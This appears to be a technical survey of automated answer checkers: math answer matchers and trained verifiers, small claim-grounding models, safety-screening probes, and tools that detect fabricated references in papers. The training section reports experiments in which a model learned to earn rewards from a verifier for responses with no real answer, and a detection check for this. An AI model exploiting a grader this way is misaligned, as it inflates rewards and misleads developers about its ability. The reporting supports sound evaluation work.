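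Many false alarms have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and compared each rewrite with its original using four matcher configurations. Every rejection was therefore a false alarm, and nobody had to label the results. The false-alarm rates ranged from 4.8% to 46.2%. Two of the configurations were Math-Verify with different extraction settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the setting that looks for typeset formulas.

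These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary users. Xin tested the two settings separately, though Hugging Face recommends using them together, and real responses don't contain every kind of rewrite equally often. Still, a published score is hard to interpret without knowing the matcher's settings.

Xin also found a predictable kind of false acceptance. One matcher allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000, which makes sense for a measured length but not for a count. It rejects 51 when the reference is 50 but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. In the test, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

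Rules can do much worse on more complicated answers. *StudyBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level problem solving, marks answers with rules first, then uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to check the ones the rules reject. Of 6,720 answers from a small model, the rules accepted 739 and the language model another 1,753. If all the accepted answers are correct, the rules alone reject at least 70% of correct answers (their false-alarm rate).

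When a matcher and a judge model disagree, the judge is often right. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined 168 disagreements between the matcher Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 on answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. People sided with o3 in 94% of them. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reported a less one-sided result. GPT-5.5 accepted some responses that a strict matcher rejected, and about 68% of these were correct or had a faulty reference answer. The matcher was apparently right about the rest.

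### CompassVerifier and VerifierBench

*CompassVerifier* presents a family of trained verifiers with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and labels the response correct, incorrect or invalid. Invalid responses include truncated responses, repetitive responses and refusals to answer.

Its developers, mainly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, collected over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models. They had three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, mark the responses, and discarded as too easy any response on which all three agreed. The larger DeepSeek-V3 then marked the rest several times with different prompts. The developers added the responses on which its verdicts agreed to the training pool. People labelled the disputed cases, and most of the valuable ones went into a test set called VerifierBench. The developers left out proofs,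 open-ended questions and numerical answers for which the acceptable tolerance was unclear.

A model had labelled the training pool, so some of the labels were wrong. Experts reviewed 5,000 examples and wrote down why verdicts had failed. The developers sorted these reasons into more than 20 types of error and generated training examples for these types. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite reference formulas in equivalent forms, which an algebra program checked. The two additions raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 87.5%.

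The table compares CompassVerifier with rules, general models and two later checkers. The figures for the rules and the 2026 models come from *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026).

| Checker | Accuracy on VerifierBench |
|---|---|
| Exact text match | 61.5% |
| Math-Verify | 59.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion parameters | 85.0% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | 90.8% |
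| GPT-5.4-Mini | 90.8% |
| SCI-Verifier, 8 billion parameters | 93.0% |
| AutoVerifier | 93.1% |

About six in ten items in VerifierBench are incorrect or invalid, so a program that rejected everything would do about as well as Math-Verify. But Math-Verify was built for mathematics, and VerifierBench also covers general knowledge and reasoning, with many answers that are not formulas.

The comparison with GPT-4.1 also gives CompassVerifier an advantage, because the general models had to give a verdict without reasoning first. DeepSeek-V3, which scored 79.1%, had a further disadvantage because the test set consists largely of cases on which its own verdicts had conflicted. The largest CompassVerifier still beat DeepSeek-V3 by 89.7% to 81.8% on the hard part of VerifyBench, a test set from another group.

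A year later, GPT-5.4-Mini matched the accuracy of the largest CompassVerifier without special training. Higher accuracy is therefore no longer a reason to choose CompassVerifier, though a trained verifier may still suit an operator who wants to run the checker in-house and keep it unchanged for years.

AutoVerifier uses a model's recurring marking errors to write rules in code. GPT-5.5 examines the current checker's mistakes on 5,000 labelled examples and drafts rules that return correct, incorrect or no verdict. AutoVerifier keeps a rule only if it causes no new errors on the 5,000 examples. One rule accepts 6.79 as a match for "6.79 Nm", provided the question specifies newton metres. When no rule applies, GPT-5.4-Mini decides.

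On four benchmarks, the rules decided 32% of the items and never contradicted the labels. They cut model calls by about a third and raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1%. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 80 of the remaining disagreements with the labels and traced 53 to doubtful labels or ambiguous questions. AutoVerifier's 0.1-point lead over SCI-Verifier is therefore meaningless, and these benchmarks can no longer reliably distinguish between the best checkers.

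### What the errors do to a score

A false alarm lowers a model's score and a false acceptance raises it. With *b*, *a* and *f* as before (base rate, false-acceptance rate and false-alarm rate):

measured score = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *ba*

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The rule-based checker had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and accepted no wrong answers. The language-model checker had a false-alarm rate of 16.2% and a false-acceptance rate of 33.6%. The table applies these rates to three imaginary models.

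| True score | Measured by rules | Measured by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.9% | 43.6% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% |

For the middle model, the language-model checker gives a score closer to the true one than the rules do, but only because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. It more than doubles the score of the weakest model, because that model has the most wrong answers to accept. Each checker multiplies the true difference between two models by 1 − *a* − *f*, which is about 0.9 for the rules and 0.5 for the language-model checker. The true gap between the weakest and strongest models is 70 points, but it comes out as 63 with the rules and 35 with the language-model checker.

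This calculation assumes that a checker has the same error rates for every model, which would leave the ranking unchanged. In practice, false alarms often depend on how a model formats its answers. The old leaderboard matcher penalised DeepSeek's models far more than most others, so it distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

### What the errors do to a training run

In a common form of reinforcement learning, training compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and makes attempts above the average more likely. Suppose three of eight attempts are right and each earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.375, so each right attempt is 0.625 above it. If the matcher wrongly rejects one of them, the average falls to 0.25 and that attempt is 0.25 below it, so training makes a correct answer less likely. If the matcher rejects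 all three, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Random errors of this kind mainly slow training. A right attempt receives a reward of 1 − *f* on average and a wrong one receives *a*, so the difference between them shrinks by the same factor as differences between scores. Some models can tolerate many such errors. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

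If a checker rejects correct answers that share some feature, the model can also learn to avoid that feature. When a checker in one experiment rejected answers in English, the model began answering in Chinese. Hugging Face recommends using this effect deliberately by switching off Math-Verify's repair of malformed formulas during training, so that the model learns to write valid ones.

False acceptances are more dangerous than false rejections because they allow grader hacking if the model can learn to cause them. In an experiment with a deliberately flawed checker, a model ended up with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

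Huang and colleagues saw the same thing happen without planting anything. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different rewards and measured its average score on six mathematics benchmarks. With Math-Verify alone it reached 55.0%. In the second run, a small general reasoning model rechecked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The score rose to 57.3%, and training took 26% longer. (Gupta and Joshi cite a similar arrangement that gained 2.6 to 2.8 points for only 6% more time per training step.)

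For the third run, Huang and colleagues first trained the small model specifically for checking. On labelled examples, this raised the share of correct answers it recovered, among those the rules had missed, from 49% to 62%. It was worse as a reward, however, with a best score of 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o marked fewer and fewer of the same kind of responses as correct. The model being trained had learned to get rewards for responses with no real answer in them, and its accuracy collapsed. Trained verifiers can be induced to accept empty or irrelevant answers, and a test on ordinary responses does not reveal this weakness.

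Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning seem to resist this better. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify, one such verifier, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout the training run. CompassVerifier also gives its verdict directly, and its developers trained better models with it as the reward than with Math-Verify. But these were only a few runs with small models, and a more capable model might find weaknesses that the small ones did not.

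*StudyBench* uses only its rules as a training reward because the answers they accept are almost certainly right, even though they miss most correct answers. Aggarwal and colleagues, who train models to produce matrices and piecewise functions, consider a strong language-model verifier essential for such answers. Developers who use such a verifier can copy a precaution from Huang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training problems at every saved stage of the run. If the reward keeps rising while those marks fall, the model is learning to exploit the verifier.

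## Checking claims against a source with small models

Many assistants use a search system to fetch a few passages, which the model then summarises or uses to answer a question. Nobody has written a reference answer, but a checker can compare the model's answer with the passages. Models often add details that the passages don't contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the rate of such errors on Vectara's October 2026 summarisation leaderboard ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the latest models of four leading developers.

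A passage entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the sentence. Researchers call this relation textual entailment and usually distinguish three cases: the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Fact-checking models normally merge the last two, so "unsupported" also covers true sentences that have no basis in the passage.

### From an answer to a score

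The operator first splits the answer into claims, often simply its sentences, and pairs each claim with every passage that might support it. The model, *M*, gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and the highest of these becomes the claim's score:

score(claim) = max[*M*(passage 1, claim), *M*(passage 2, claim), …]

A claim passes if its score against at least one passage exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. A claim that combines facts from two passages will fail unless the operator joins the passages into one.

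*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example of a claim that is only partly supported. In an interview, one speaker explains that airlines blame the weather and labour problems, which they consider outside their control. The other speaker, an expert, accepts this excuse for the weather but not for labour. A model then summarises the interview in one sentence containing four facts.

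| Fact in the summary | Does the interview support it? |
|---|---|
| Some airlines say the weather is beyond their control | Yes |
| Some airlines say labour problems are beyond their control | Yes |
| Experts disagree about the weather | No |
| Experts disagree about labour problems | Yes |

The whole sentence is unsupported because one of its facts is unsupported. A checker that looked for shared words would probably pass it, since everything the summary mentions also appears in the interview.

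Checking each fact separately shows where the error is, but a claim typically contains two to four facts, so it takes two to four times as many checks. Tang and colleagues found that splitting claims this way didn't reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points, and their own best model lost 1.4. Scores also didn't improve when GPT-4 rewrote sentences to stand alone, for example by replacing "it" with the noun it refers to. Such rewriting may still help when a system has to search for the right passage first.

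### Training on manufactured errors

Human-labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate training examples. They split human-written claims into facts and, for each fact, asked GPT-4 for two sentences that support it only when combined. For the shop with the 30-day return period, the fact might be that Ana can return her laptop until 31 March. The two sentences could be "Ana's laptop arrived on 1 March" and "Customers can return laptops within 30 days of delivery".

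GPT-4 then wrote one passage that included both sentences and another that left one out. The first passage supports the claim and the second normally doesn't, which GPT-4 confirmed in a separate check. Because the passages are otherwise similar, a small model can't classify both correctly by matching words and has to learn to notice the missing information.

A second procedure started from real documents to make the passages look more natural. GPT-4 summarised part of a document in one sentence. Code then deleted the sentences of that part one at a time, and GPT-4 decided after each deletion whether the rest still supported the summary.

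The two procedures produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong, and trained a model with 770 million parameters on the mixture. GPT-4 had also labelled the manufactured examples, so some of its mistakes probably passed into the smaller model.

### MiniCheck and GPT-4

To test the result, Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labelled datasets into a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. Its roughly 13,000 test claims come from sources including news summaries, meeting summaries, search-engine answers and Wikipedia. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. AlignScore, the best earlier specialised model, scored 70.4% after training on 4.7 million examples.

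Running the whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, or about $0.02 and $8.20 per 1,000 claims. The MiniCheck figure assumes a graphics processor (GPU) rented at $0.80 an hour, which implies that the test took about 18 minutes, or 0.08 seconds per claim.

A single answer can require many checks. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts, each of which must be compared with five documents. At those prices, checking one biography would cost $1.07 to $1.69 with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck.

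Matching GPT-4 was not a high standard, though, since each model's two error rates still averaged about 25%.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The benchmark now has an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and 29,320 test claims. The table compares MiniCheck's successors. The scores for MiniCheck and GPT-4 cover only the original ten datasets.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.77 billion | 74.7% |
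| GPT-4 | not published | 75.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| Nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| JEV 1.13.0 | not published | 78.7% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |

Bespoke Labs trained Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on examples generated by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes the model's success to careful selection of this data.

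ThinknCheck writes a short reason before its verdict. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) found that the model's score fell to 57.5% when they trained it to answer directly, and concluded that reasoning is essential for a model of this size. But a version of MiniCheck with only 355 million parameters scored 72.7% without writing reasons, so the direct-answer version of ThinknCheck may have been badly trained. ThinknCheck also had the advantage of training on 24,100 examples from the benchmark's own development set.

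The last four models in the table are decision models. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines these as models that take a text and questions with fixed answer options, and return a probability for each option without writing text. They fall between small checking models and judge models because they can answer any closed question. Several companies have released decision models, including Cloudflare, which makes Clef. The largest have 27 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as MiniCheck.

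Progress has been uneven across datasets. Nimble-v4-max averages 78.4% on the original ten, 3.7 points above MiniCheck. Its largest gain is on Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources, where the score rose from 72.2% to 87.1%. On answers to experts' questions, it scores 60.4% and MiniCheck scores 59.0%, both close to guessing. MiniCheck still scores slightly higher on one set of news summaries, although that set contains only 57 unsupported claims.

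Combining several models has not clearly raised accuracy. GauntletScore, a commercial product, checks claims with up to three models from different providers and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. In its makers' own test, it scored 79.5%, level with the best single model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, its lead over the strictest of its three models was not statistically significant.

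### Which errors get through

Checkers with similar scores can make different mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims from the benchmark. The two checkers had almost equal balanced accuracy, at 73.3% for JEV and 73.8% for GPT-6. However, JEV accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 accepted only 14.1%. JEV wrongly rejected fewer supported claims, about 18% compared with GPT-6's 27%.

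Checking 1,000 claims cost $0.048 with JEV and $8.93 with GPT-6, about 186 times as much. In 2024, too, a leading general model cost hundreds of times as much as a cheap specialised checker. An operator who mainly wants to stop invented statements may still prefer GPT-6, or may raise JEV's threshold and accept more false alarms. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only JEV's most confident 35% of verdicts, its false-acceptance rate on those claims fell to 2.1%, but the other 65% would need a different check.

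RAGTruth indicates how useful the flags would be in a live service, because only 1,269 of its 16,371 claims are unsupported. The rates Hobbs and Hinson report imply that GauntletScore flagged about 1,150 of these claims and 2,280 supported ones, so only a third of its flags were right. One of its component models, used alone, flagged about 1,000 unsupported claims and 1,100 supported ones. Nearly half of its flags were right, but it missed more than twice as many unsupported claims as GauntletScore.

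### Speed and exact arithmetic

*Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) describes a small open decision model, with 398 million parameters, that takes 4.9 milliseconds per decision on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and 60 milliseconds on a laptop CPU. At one decision per sentence, a laptop could check a ten-sentence answer against one passage in about 0.6 seconds.

The model also includes a rule engine, ordinary code that finds amounts, dates and times in the text, compares or adds them, and passes the results to the neural network, which learns when to rely on them. For the question "Is the total over the limit?", the network can use the exact comparison instead of estimating from the words. The model answered 93.0% of questions correctly on business documents such as invoices and support tickets, more than any of five much larger general models. But Jothi generated both these documents and much of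 the training data with code. Although the test documents used different templates, real invoices may vary more.

### Screening outputs for harmful content

Small models also screen outputs for harmful content. The classifier checks whether a response belongs to a prohibited category, so it needs no source passage. It has to run on every exchange, including the great majority that are harmless.

Anthropic estimated the running cost of its screening classifiers by sampling 1,000 exchanges from its chat service and counting the tokens each classifier would read and write. A general model that reasons before its verdict generates extra text for every exchange, while the trained output classifier directly returns a number. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) concludes that the classifiers add no significant cost on real traffic, though even a small percentage increase is expensive for a service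 with millions of users.

Running a probe first can reduce the computation further. A probe is a tiny classifier that uses the internal values a language model has already computed while processing the text, so it adds almost no work. It checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, cites an experiment in which this arrangement kept most of the larger classifier's performance and needed little more computation than the probe alone.

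With *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the costs of the two stages and *e* for the share of exchanges that the probe passes on:

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

If the larger classifier adds 20% to the compute for a response and the probe adds 0.1%, the average addition is 0.7% when the probe sends 3% of exchanges to the classifier. Wrong refusals also become rarer, because the system refuses a request only if both stages flag it. If the probe flags 3% of harmless requests and the larger classifier wrongly flags one in fifty of those, the system refuses 600 harmless requests in a million. But the larger classifier never checks the harmful outputs that the probe misses.

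### Unfamiliar text, missing reasons and wrong sources

A small model can do no better than guessing on text unlike its training data. Rao and colleagues found that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 50.0% on scientific claims, the level expected from guessing, and 51.3% on school arithmetic problems that they had turned into documents with right and wrong claims. ThinknCheck scored 64.7% and 52.2% on the same two tests. Training it on about 1,000 more scientific and arithmetic examples raised these scores to 66.4% and 61.0%, still too low to rely on.

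Detectors that mark individual words also perform worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes a model that gives every token of an answer a probability of being unsupported and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted span, which shows a reviewer where to look. *RAGognizer* (2026) compared such detectors by how often they rank a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where guessing would give 50%. LettuceDetect scored 91.9% on questions from RAGTruth, the dataset it had trained on, but only 60.9% to 77.0% on three others. HHEM-2.1-Open, an openly available checker from Vectara, averaged 67.5% over all four.

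Language matters too. MiniCheck trained only on English, and Tang and colleagues had no suitable data for testing it in other languages.

A reviewer can't tell from a low score what is wrong with a claim. Highlighted spans and separate facts help locate the problem, and ThinknCheck's written reasons may help further, although a plausible reason can accompany a wrong verdict. The score may also be misleading as a probability. Among claims that JEV scored as about 5% likely to be supported, human annotators had marked 29% as supported. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) points out that an unreliable probability can't be detected from a single answer, so an operator has to compare a sample of scores with human labels.

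Even a correct verdict shows only that the passage supports the claim, which may still be false, as in the example of the shop's outdated return policy. If the source is wrong, the checker will also flag true answers that contradict it, so somebody has to keep the source collection accurate and current.

### Running a checker on one's own hardware

An operator who downloads a model can rerun old checks years later with the same weights. With a hosted model, the provider decides how long each version remains available. Hobbs and Hinson used dated versions of three commercial models, but they warn that an exact rerun may become impossible and plan to switch to models they host themselves. Do Rosario and Atef found that two runs of JEV on the same 495 claims gave different verdicts on 7 of them.

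Local checking also keeps confidential documents in-house, which may matter more to a hospital or law firm than a few points of accuracy. It is much cheaper than using a hosted general model, but it may not be cheaper than using a low-priced hosted decision model. A GPU rented at $0.80 an hour costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At JEV's price, $0.80 pays for about 17,000 claims, so the rented GPU is cheaper only if the operator checks more than that per hour. A model small enough to run on a computer the operator already owns avoids most of this expense.

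## Checking references with database rules and language models

A language model writing a bibliography may cite papers that don't exist. An invented reference can have believable authors, a real journal and a page range, so readers may not notice until someone tries to find the paper. A checker can look the reference up in public databases, which list most published research, or ask a language model whether the entry seems right. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested both approaches on the same 2,526 bibliography entries.

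### Fabricated references at conferences

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, searched the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, accepted in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 fabricated citations from just over 50 papers, each of which had passed at least three reviewers. One citation names "John Doe and Jane Smith" as the authors of a real article, and another gives the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Many are harder to spot, with ordinary names, a real journal and a DOI that leads nowhere. (A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that links to a publication.)

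The problem is growing. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with such citations at three computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 275 at the same conferences in 2025.

Conferences have started to screen for hallucinated references. ICLR (2025), another large machine-learning conference, declared them a violation of its ethics code and rejects papers that contain them without further review. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, too many for people to look up every reference, so it ran an automated checker. Kim and colleagues note that this checker had a significant false-alarm rate. ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, also used an automated system in its final checks for 2026 and found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature.

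### How rules and models check an entry

The benchmark contains 1,036 correct entries and 1,490 wrong ones. Nearly all the correct entries are for papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the wrong entries by altering real ones, and a language model invented others. Only 108 come from real incidents. There are 14 kinds of error. In one, the title is slightly off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need". In another, the entry describes a real paper but names the wrong conference, such as ICML instead of NeurIPS. Some entries describe papers that don't exist, as did 40 of the 72 real cases that Kim and colleagues classified.

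Their rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, starts with cheap checks. It rejects publication years in the future and asks the DOI registry whether the DOI exists. Then it searches the databases Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar for the title and first author, and scores each record it finds:

match score = 0.7 × title similarity + 0.3 × author overlap

Author overlap is the number of names in both lists divided by the number of distinct names across the two lists. For an entry titled "Attention Is All You Want" with the right authors, the title similarity is about 0.88, so the record of the real paper scores 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.92. The tool then compares the highest-scoring record with the entry field by field, which should reveal the wrong word in the title.

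The comparison has to allow for harmless differences. The tool has a list of alternative names for 17 conferences, so "NIPS" matches "NeurIPS". Journal abbreviations outside the list, such as "ACM Trans. Graph.", caused many false alarms. If the tool can neither confirm nor contradict an entry, it leaves it undecided.

The language models received only the entry and classified it from memory as valid, hallucinated or uncertain. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 could also run up to five database searches per entry.

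### Results on the public development set

This part of the benchmark has 1,119 entries, of which 606 are wrong. The false-acceptance rate is 100% minus the share of wrong entries caught.

| Checker | Wrong entries caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 with database access | 97% | 48% |
| Rule-based tool | 82% | 5% |
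| Rule-based tool, then Sonnet 4.6 for undecided entries | 99% | 4% |

DOI lookup misses most errors because a wrong entry can have a real DOI or no DOI at all. In the figures for the rule-based tool, undecided entries, which are 14% of the total, count as accepted. If they counted as flagged, the tool would catch 99% of the wrong entries but have a false-alarm rate of 14%. A conference that sends undecided entries to a person should plan for these rates.

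Rules and models miss different errors. GPT-5.1, working from memory, caught only 45% of entries with another paper's authors and 58% of those with a slightly wrong title. The tool caught 99% and 88% respectively, because it can compare the exact words with a record. But it caught only 44% of the invented conferences, while GPT-5.1 caught them all.

Giving GPT-5.1 the tool's findings in its prompt did not combine these strengths. It still caught only 48% of the entries with the wrong authors, because it often dismissed the mismatches in those findings as database errors.

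Kim and colleagues developed their tool alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories partly mirror the tool's checks. They therefore treat the last two rows of the table as an upper bound and leave them out of their ranking. The choice of correct entries also favours the tool. A paper was included only if its title appeared in at least two databases, so the benchmark has few of the obscure papers that a database tool would struggle to confirm.

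Results on other data are mixed. On 341 journal references that ChatGPT had written and other researchers had checked by hand, the tool caught 93% of the wrong entries and had a false-alarm rate of 8%. It identified every invented article but only 3 of the 12 real articles with wrong authors. Of 152 correct biomedical references, it flagged 11% and left 71% undecided, so it confirmed fewer than one in five.

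The result in the last row owes less to the language model than it seems to. The tool passed 237 entries on to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet flagged 151, accepted 2 and left 84 undecided, and the table counts those 84 as flagged. Flagging all 237 without asking a model would therefore have changed only two verdicts. (The tool also confirmed more of the real papers in this experiment than it did on its own, which is why the false-alarm rate is 4% and not 14%.)

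More than nine in ten of those 237 entries were wrong, which would be very unusual in a real bibliography. Sonnet was more useful on the biomedical references, where the tool had left many correct entries undecided. With Sonnet as the second stage, every correct entry received a verdict, but 19% of them were wrongly flagged.

### Why database access raised false alarms

With database access, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the wrong entries instead of 84%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. When Sonnet 4.6 could choose when to call the rule-based tool, its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 43%, although the tool alone had a rate of 5%.

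The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing, but a real paper is often missing from one database and present in another. Suppose each of three databases lacks 10% of real papers, independently of the others. Then about 27% of real papers (1 − 0.9³) are missing from at least one database, but only 0.1% (0.1³) are missing from all three.

To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title and applied different rules to the same results. Flagging entries missing from at least one database caught 84% of the wrong entries, but with a false-alarm rate of 73%. Flagging only those missing from all three lowered the false-alarm rate to 5%, but caught only 25% of the wrong entries. Most of the errors it missed were in entries for real papers, whose titles are in the databases even if the conference or another detail is wrong.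 A checker therefore also has to compare the other fields, as the rule-based tool does.

A failed search can also look like a missing paper, so a checker should report an entry whose search failed as undecided, not as fabricated. Databases limit how many requests a user can make, and some refuse requests without a valid key. When the researchers fixed their access keys and slowed their requests, the share of entries with at least one incomplete lookup fell from 54% to 10%. The run also became faster because the program no longer spent time on retries.

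### What a flag is worth

Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of fabricated references for a conference, or 20 in every 1,000. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each catch 18 of those 20. Sonnet also flags 158 correct references, so about one in ten of its flags is right. DeepSeek flags 688 correct references, so only one in 39 of its flags is right. At two minutes per flag, a person would need about 6 hours to review Sonnet's flags and 24 hours to review DeepSeek's.

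The rule-based tool's flags are more often right, at about one in four, but it misses more of the errors. At a conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each, even this tool would raise about 25,000 false alarms, which would take more than 800 hours to review.

The true base rate may be much lower than 2%. If the NeurIPS papers also had about 50 references each, GPTZero's 100 confirmed fabrications would be about 0.04% of the total. That is a minimum, since GPTZero probably missed some. Even at 0.5%, only one in 13 of the rule-based tool's flags would be right. Kim and colleagues advise against rejecting papers automatically. They recommend showing authors the evidence for each flag and letting them clear it by supplying a valid identifier or database record.

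False alarms also affect some authors more than others. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false-alarm rate was 44% for ICML papers and 9% for papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Every correct CVPR entry had a DOI, while no correct ICML entry did.

Recent papers are the hardest to check, because a language model's training data may not include them. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 41% on papers from 2021–2023 and 76% on papers from 2024–2025. When reminded that its knowledge had a cutoff date, it stopped wrongly flagging recent papers but left 94% of the recent entries and 53% of the older ones undecided. Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate stayed at about 12% on the recent papers, possibly because its training data included many of them.

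### Cheap models and the cost of checking

Small models cost little to run, but they flagged almost everything. Four versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, caught at least 97% of the wrong entries but also flagged at least 94% of the correct ones. If 2% of references were wrong, about 2% of the flags would be right, so a person would learn almost nothing from a flag and would still have to look up nearly every reference. Larger versions were no better than the smallest.

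Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was more selective but still had a false-alarm rate of 44%. Kim and colleagues used an automatic search to find a better prompt for it. On a separate test set, the new prompt lowered the false-alarm rate from 47% to 22%, but it also lowered the share of wrong entries caught from 87% to 75%. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.7, using the ordinary prompt, caught 90% of wrong entries with a false-alarm rate of 21%.

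The table gives the estimated model charges and the median time per entry. The charges for the first three checkers are based on list prices from May 2026 and an assumed length for each request.

| Checker | Cost per 1,000 entries | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.25 | 7.4 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.55 | 2.0 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 7.3 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 with database access | $5.61 | 9.2 seconds |

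The rule-based tool has no model charge and averaged 2.4 seconds per entry when its database access worked well. Model price alone is a poor measure of the total cost of checking, because for every 1,000 references, choosing DeepSeek over Sonnet would save $2.75 but add about 18 hours of human review.

### The same models in May and September

Kim and colleagues ran two of the models on the development set on 5 May 2026 and again on 2 September. They used the same model names, prompt, entries and settings, but the results changed considerably.

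| Model | Caught in May | Caught in September | False alarms in May | False alarms in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 92% | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 91% | 7% | 15% |

Both models caught more errors in September, but Opus's false-alarm rate doubled, so an operator who had planned staffing around the May figure would have had about twice as many false alarms to review. The models also swapped places on F1 score, although the gap was tiny both times.

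The cause is unclear. The researchers accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, so the change may be in how these companies process requests rather than in the models themselves. Users see only the model's name, which stayed the same, so they can notice such a change only by rerunning a fixed set of labelled entries from time to time.

The wording of the prompt can have an even larger effect. In a test with 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58% to 21%, but the share of errors it caught also fell, from 91% to 72%. When the prompt encouraged Sonnet 4.6 to answer "uncertain", its false-alarm rate on the entries it decided fell from 12% to under 2%, but the share of errors it caught fell from 91% to 67%. The ranking of the four models in this test hardly changed. A published comparison can therefore help an operator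 choose a model, even though its error rates may not hold for another prompt.

### Does a wrong conference make a reference fabricated?

In all the figures so far, a real paper cited with the wrong conference counts as an error that a checker should catch. That makes sense for an author correcting a bibliography. But when a conference rejects papers over fabricated references, flagging such an entry could mean accusing someone of inventing a paper that exists.

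Conferences disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. Kim and colleagues report that ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title, and explicitly exclude wrong conferences and swapped author lists. ICLR's definition also covers "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", while ACL gives no definition. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing-education research, counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and the reference contained verifiably fabricated information.

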